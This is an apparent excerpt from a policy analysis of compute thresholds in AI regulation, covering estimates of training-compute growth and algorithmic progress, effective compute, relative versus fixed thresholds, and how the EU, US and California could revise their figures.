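If a rule is meant to spot new dangers, its threshold should therefore rise with the largest training runs, where those dangers will probably appear first. To contain a known danger, the threshold would have to fall as less compute is needed to produce it, and before long the rule would cover anyone with a million dollars to spend. Pilz and his co-authors doubt that regulating the largest developers would be enough by then. They want governments to prepare for dangerous abilities becoming widely available, for example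 by building defences, or to intervene in the spread of the worst ones.

### How long a factor of ten lasts

A quantity that grows by a factor of r each year takes 12 / log10(r) months to grow tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, so it grows tenfold in about 17 months. The 90 per cent interval around that estimate is four- to sixfold, which gives a range of 15 to 20 months. Epoch AI's longer series on notable models, which begins in 2010, shows growth of 4.4 times a year, or tenfold in about 19 months.

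Recent growth has been less steady than these figures suggest. Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 23 months later, which is almost exactly fivefold growth a year. Grok 4 followed five months later and was only slightly larger, at about 5 × 10^26, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. If growth had continued at fivefold a year, the largest run would now be around 5 × 10^27. Either somebody has trained such a model without disclosing its size, or the trend has paused.

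There is some evidence that growth in training compute paused, at least until early this year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho remarks that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much increase in training compute.

Limits on chip production could also slow growth, and for longer. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, so most of the increase in compute has come from higher spending and only a little from better chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic could expand faster than the world's supply of AI computing because they started with a modest share of it. Within a few years they may hold a much larger share, and after that their growth would depend on how many chips the industry can make. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold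 a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, a tenfold increase would take 30 months.

Even so, the thresholds are already small compared with the machines in use. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips. If a developer could use all of it for one training run, at 40 per cent of the chips' rated 16-bit speed, the run would pass 10^25 operations in under five hours and 10^26 in two days.

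### How fast algorithms improve

The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. For a while the standard estimate came from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). The paper used data on 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold reduction could take anywhere from 17 to 47 months.

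*The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar figure from the falling price of using AI models. It looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware costs, which left a gain of about three times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists both results alongside Dario Amodei's guess of about four times a year.

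Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many different tests on one scale, has a main estimate of a factor of six a year. The paper's direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave a central figure of ten. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is higher still, with a weighted average of 60 across levels of ability and a median of 16. Its author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is also the lead author of the proposal to forbid training above 10^24 operations, and fast progress would be a reason for a cap that low.

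Ho now guesses that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of two to 50 times, but says this guess might change from one day to the next.

| What is changing | Factor per year | Months for a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5 | 17 |
| Largest runs, if they slowed to the growth in new chip capacity | 2.5 | 30 |
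| Compute needed for a fixed ability: Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 25 |
| The same: *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 25 |
| The same: *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6 | 15 |
| The same: Ho's guess in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 10 | 12 |
| The same: MIRI, median | 16 | 10 |
| The same: MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 7 |

According to the older estimates, a threshold went out of date mainly because training runs grew. According to the newer ones, algorithms improve at least as fast as training runs grow, so the case for lowering a threshold becomes as urgent as the case for raising it. It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on any single row.

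Many of these estimates come from drawing lines on a graph. A researcher picks a level of ability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measures how steeply the line falls. Each line is often based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute and came out about a month later. At that rate, the yearly gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million times. Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data, but they have to make plainly false assumptions, such as that every company has equally good methods at any given date. Ho reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that, with this assumption corrected, progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers had found.

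The high figures can also be checked by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. A tenfold gain each year would make the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, and the two models aren't different enough in design to explain that.

### Gains that depend on size

Part of the explanation may be that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a run of 10^15 operations, the transformer matched an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute, and in a run of 3 × 10^16 it matched one trained with 26 times as much. Extending that pattern to 10^23 operations gives a more than 20,000-fold gain, most of it from the transformer and from Hoffmann's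 better balance between model size and data. A more careful calculation puts the average gain at 2.23 times a year, or a factor of ten every 34 months.

The experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. If the result holds, the two ways a threshold goes out of date are linked, because some apparent algorithmic progress comes from larger runs and would slow if runs stopped growing. Developers well below the threshold would also gain less from these improvements than those above it, which weakens the case for lowering the threshold.

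Better data, by contrast, helps developers with little compute. Ho thinks it accounts for most of the gains, and some of that comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation is possible only after somebody has trained the larger model, but in Europe that model's compute doesn't count towards the smaller one's total. So a small developer can get close to a frontier model fairly soon after it appears while staying far below any threshold. For a regulator worried about known dangers, this matters more than a new design that helps only at 10^26 operations.

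### Effective compute

Researchers combine compute and algorithms in a quantity called effective compute, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed with older methods to get an equally capable model:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If methods improve by a constant factor r each year, the efficiency gain after t years is r^t. A threshold on effective compute would stay at the same level of ability, while the actual number of operations needed to reach it would keep falling.

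OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, makes a good example. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3, roughly 3.15 × 10^23 operations, but it scores substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. From that improvement Ho derives a gain of two to five times a year. Over the five years between the models, the efficiency gain is somewhere between 2^5 = 32 and 5^5 = 3,125:

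32 × (3.15 × 10^23) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25

3,125 × (3.15 × 10^23) ≈ 9.8 × 10^26

Measured in 2020 methods, this small model is either right at the European threshold or ten times over the American one. But legislators chose those thresholds in 2023 or later. If 2023 is the base year, only about two years of progress count, and the range is 1.3 × 10^24 to 7.9 × 10^24, below both thresholds. A law would have to name a base year, and that choice could decide whether it covers a model.

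It would also have to name a test, because efficiency gains differ between tasks. Ho and a co-author estimated that early reasoning models brought a gain on difficult science and mathematics questions equivalent to using about ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* limits the claim to "at least on some benchmarks", and nobody knows the figure for tasks such as planning a cyberattack. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a known test, which would inflate its measured efficiency without making it much more useful or dangerous.

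The gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the training run. If the method is worth 6 times the compute in a small run and 26 times in a larger one, no single multiplier is correct for both. Measuring the gain properly at the size of a frontier model would require training a second model of that size with the old methods, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and produce a model with little practical use.

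Companies also keep their algorithms and data secret, because these are a large part of their advantage over rivals, and the public has very little information about compute used in post-training. Only the developer could estimate its own efficiency gain with any confidence, and a high estimate would bring it more duties. Training compute has less of this problem, since an auditor can check it against the chips used and the hours they ran.

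A legislature could avoid these measurements by assuming an average rate and writing a schedule into the law. At threefold progress a year, a threshold of 10^26 in 2026 would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. Developers would know the figure well in advance. But Ho's interval runs from two to 50, so after three years the right figure could be anything from 1.25 × 10^25 down to 8 × 10^20, which is about 400 times less than GPT-3 used. The schedule would also make the number of covered models grow faster, because the threshold would fall while training runs got larger.

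### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, and that run is Grok 4, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, between the European and American figures. If somebody trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 without a vote.

The attraction is a steadier workload for the regulator. If it hired enough staff for about 15 new models a year, it would not need many more staff by 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's forecast.

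Developers, on the other hand, would find it hard to know in advance whether the law applied to them, because they would need to know the size of the largest run, which a rival may have kept secret or may still be working on. This problem is limited because the size of the largest run so far can only go up. A company that starts above the threshold may be below it by the time it finishes, but the reverse can't happen unless the company was mistaken about the threshold to begin with. Mostly it would risk preparing for duties that no longer apply.

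An official could reduce the uncertainty by announcing a figure each January for all runs that start that year. The official would need confidential compute totals from every large developer. The announcement would also reveal the size of the largest run unless the official rounded the figure, perhaps to the nearest half power of ten.

A harder problem with a threshold that rises in proportion to the largest training runs is that dangerous abilities drop out of scope. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations when a run of 10^27, the largest so far, produces the first model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold reaches 10^27 after 17 months, and another developer can then repeat the original run without being covered. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for the ability to a third each year, the rising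 threshold meets it after only ten months, at about 3.9 × 10^26. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would keep the ability in scope for 25 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the ability stays in scope for seven months under the rising threshold and 12 under the fixed one.

A law could keep covering a model once it has been above the relative threshold, but this would not cover later models of equal ability. It could also attach the costly duties to the relative threshold and require only a simple notification at a fixed one. The regulator would still hear about most of the models that can do something known to be dangerous, though the number of notifications would grow every year.

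Relative thresholds also have an odd effect on incentives. A company that trains one enormous model raises the threshold for everybody, which can exempt some of its own smaller models. No company would spend billions of dollars for that reason alone, but one that planned to train the model anyway would still benefit. And if the largest training runs stop growing, the threshold stops rising too, while better algorithms continue to make models below it more capable.

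### Who can change the figure

Most lawmakers have preferred a fixed number that somebody can revise. The EU has the strongest power to revise one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", and the AI Act Service Desk's text gives algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons. The text doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the figure. Reflecting the state of the art suggests raising it, but algorithmic improvements would be a reason to lower it if the aim is to keep the threshold at the same level of ability.

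A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts by itself. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. If the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, it slightly more than doubles in six months, so the procedure is fast enough to keep up if the Commission uses it.

The Commission has been under pressure to revise the threshold for well over a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. France had a clear interest because the models of Mistral, a French company, were only just above 10^25 FLOP. In February 2026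 the press obtained the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) includes a review of the compute threshold among the priorities in its headline. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission moved the criteria for designating individual models as systemic risks down the list. That makes the threshold more important, because the Commission would use designation to cover a dangerous model below it.

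Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act this year but, as of July, had not changed the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists AI capabilities and incidents among the topics of a meeting of national representatives on 18 November, but no new threshold. The Commission therefore appears not to have used its power to update the threshold.

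Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, expects hundreds of models to pass 10^25 over the next few years and says it is unclear how the Commission and its AI Office will supervise them all. In the Taiwanese news report *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* (聯合新聞網), he calls for a review of the standard, which legislators wrote three years ago. If the Commission kept its original aim of capturing the current generation of frontier models, the new threshold would be much higher. GPT-4 used about 2.1 times the threshold in 2023. For Grok 4 to exceed it by the same factor, the threshold would have to be 2.4 × 10^26, more than twice the American figure.

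In the United States, changing the number generally takes a new law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but Congress would have to approve the change. That would keep an important decision with elected legislators, but Congress could easily take more than 17 months to approve a new figure.

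California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature then decides. Among other things, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will apply to them, which counts against a relative threshold. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. California's November proposals left the 10^26 threshold unchanged.
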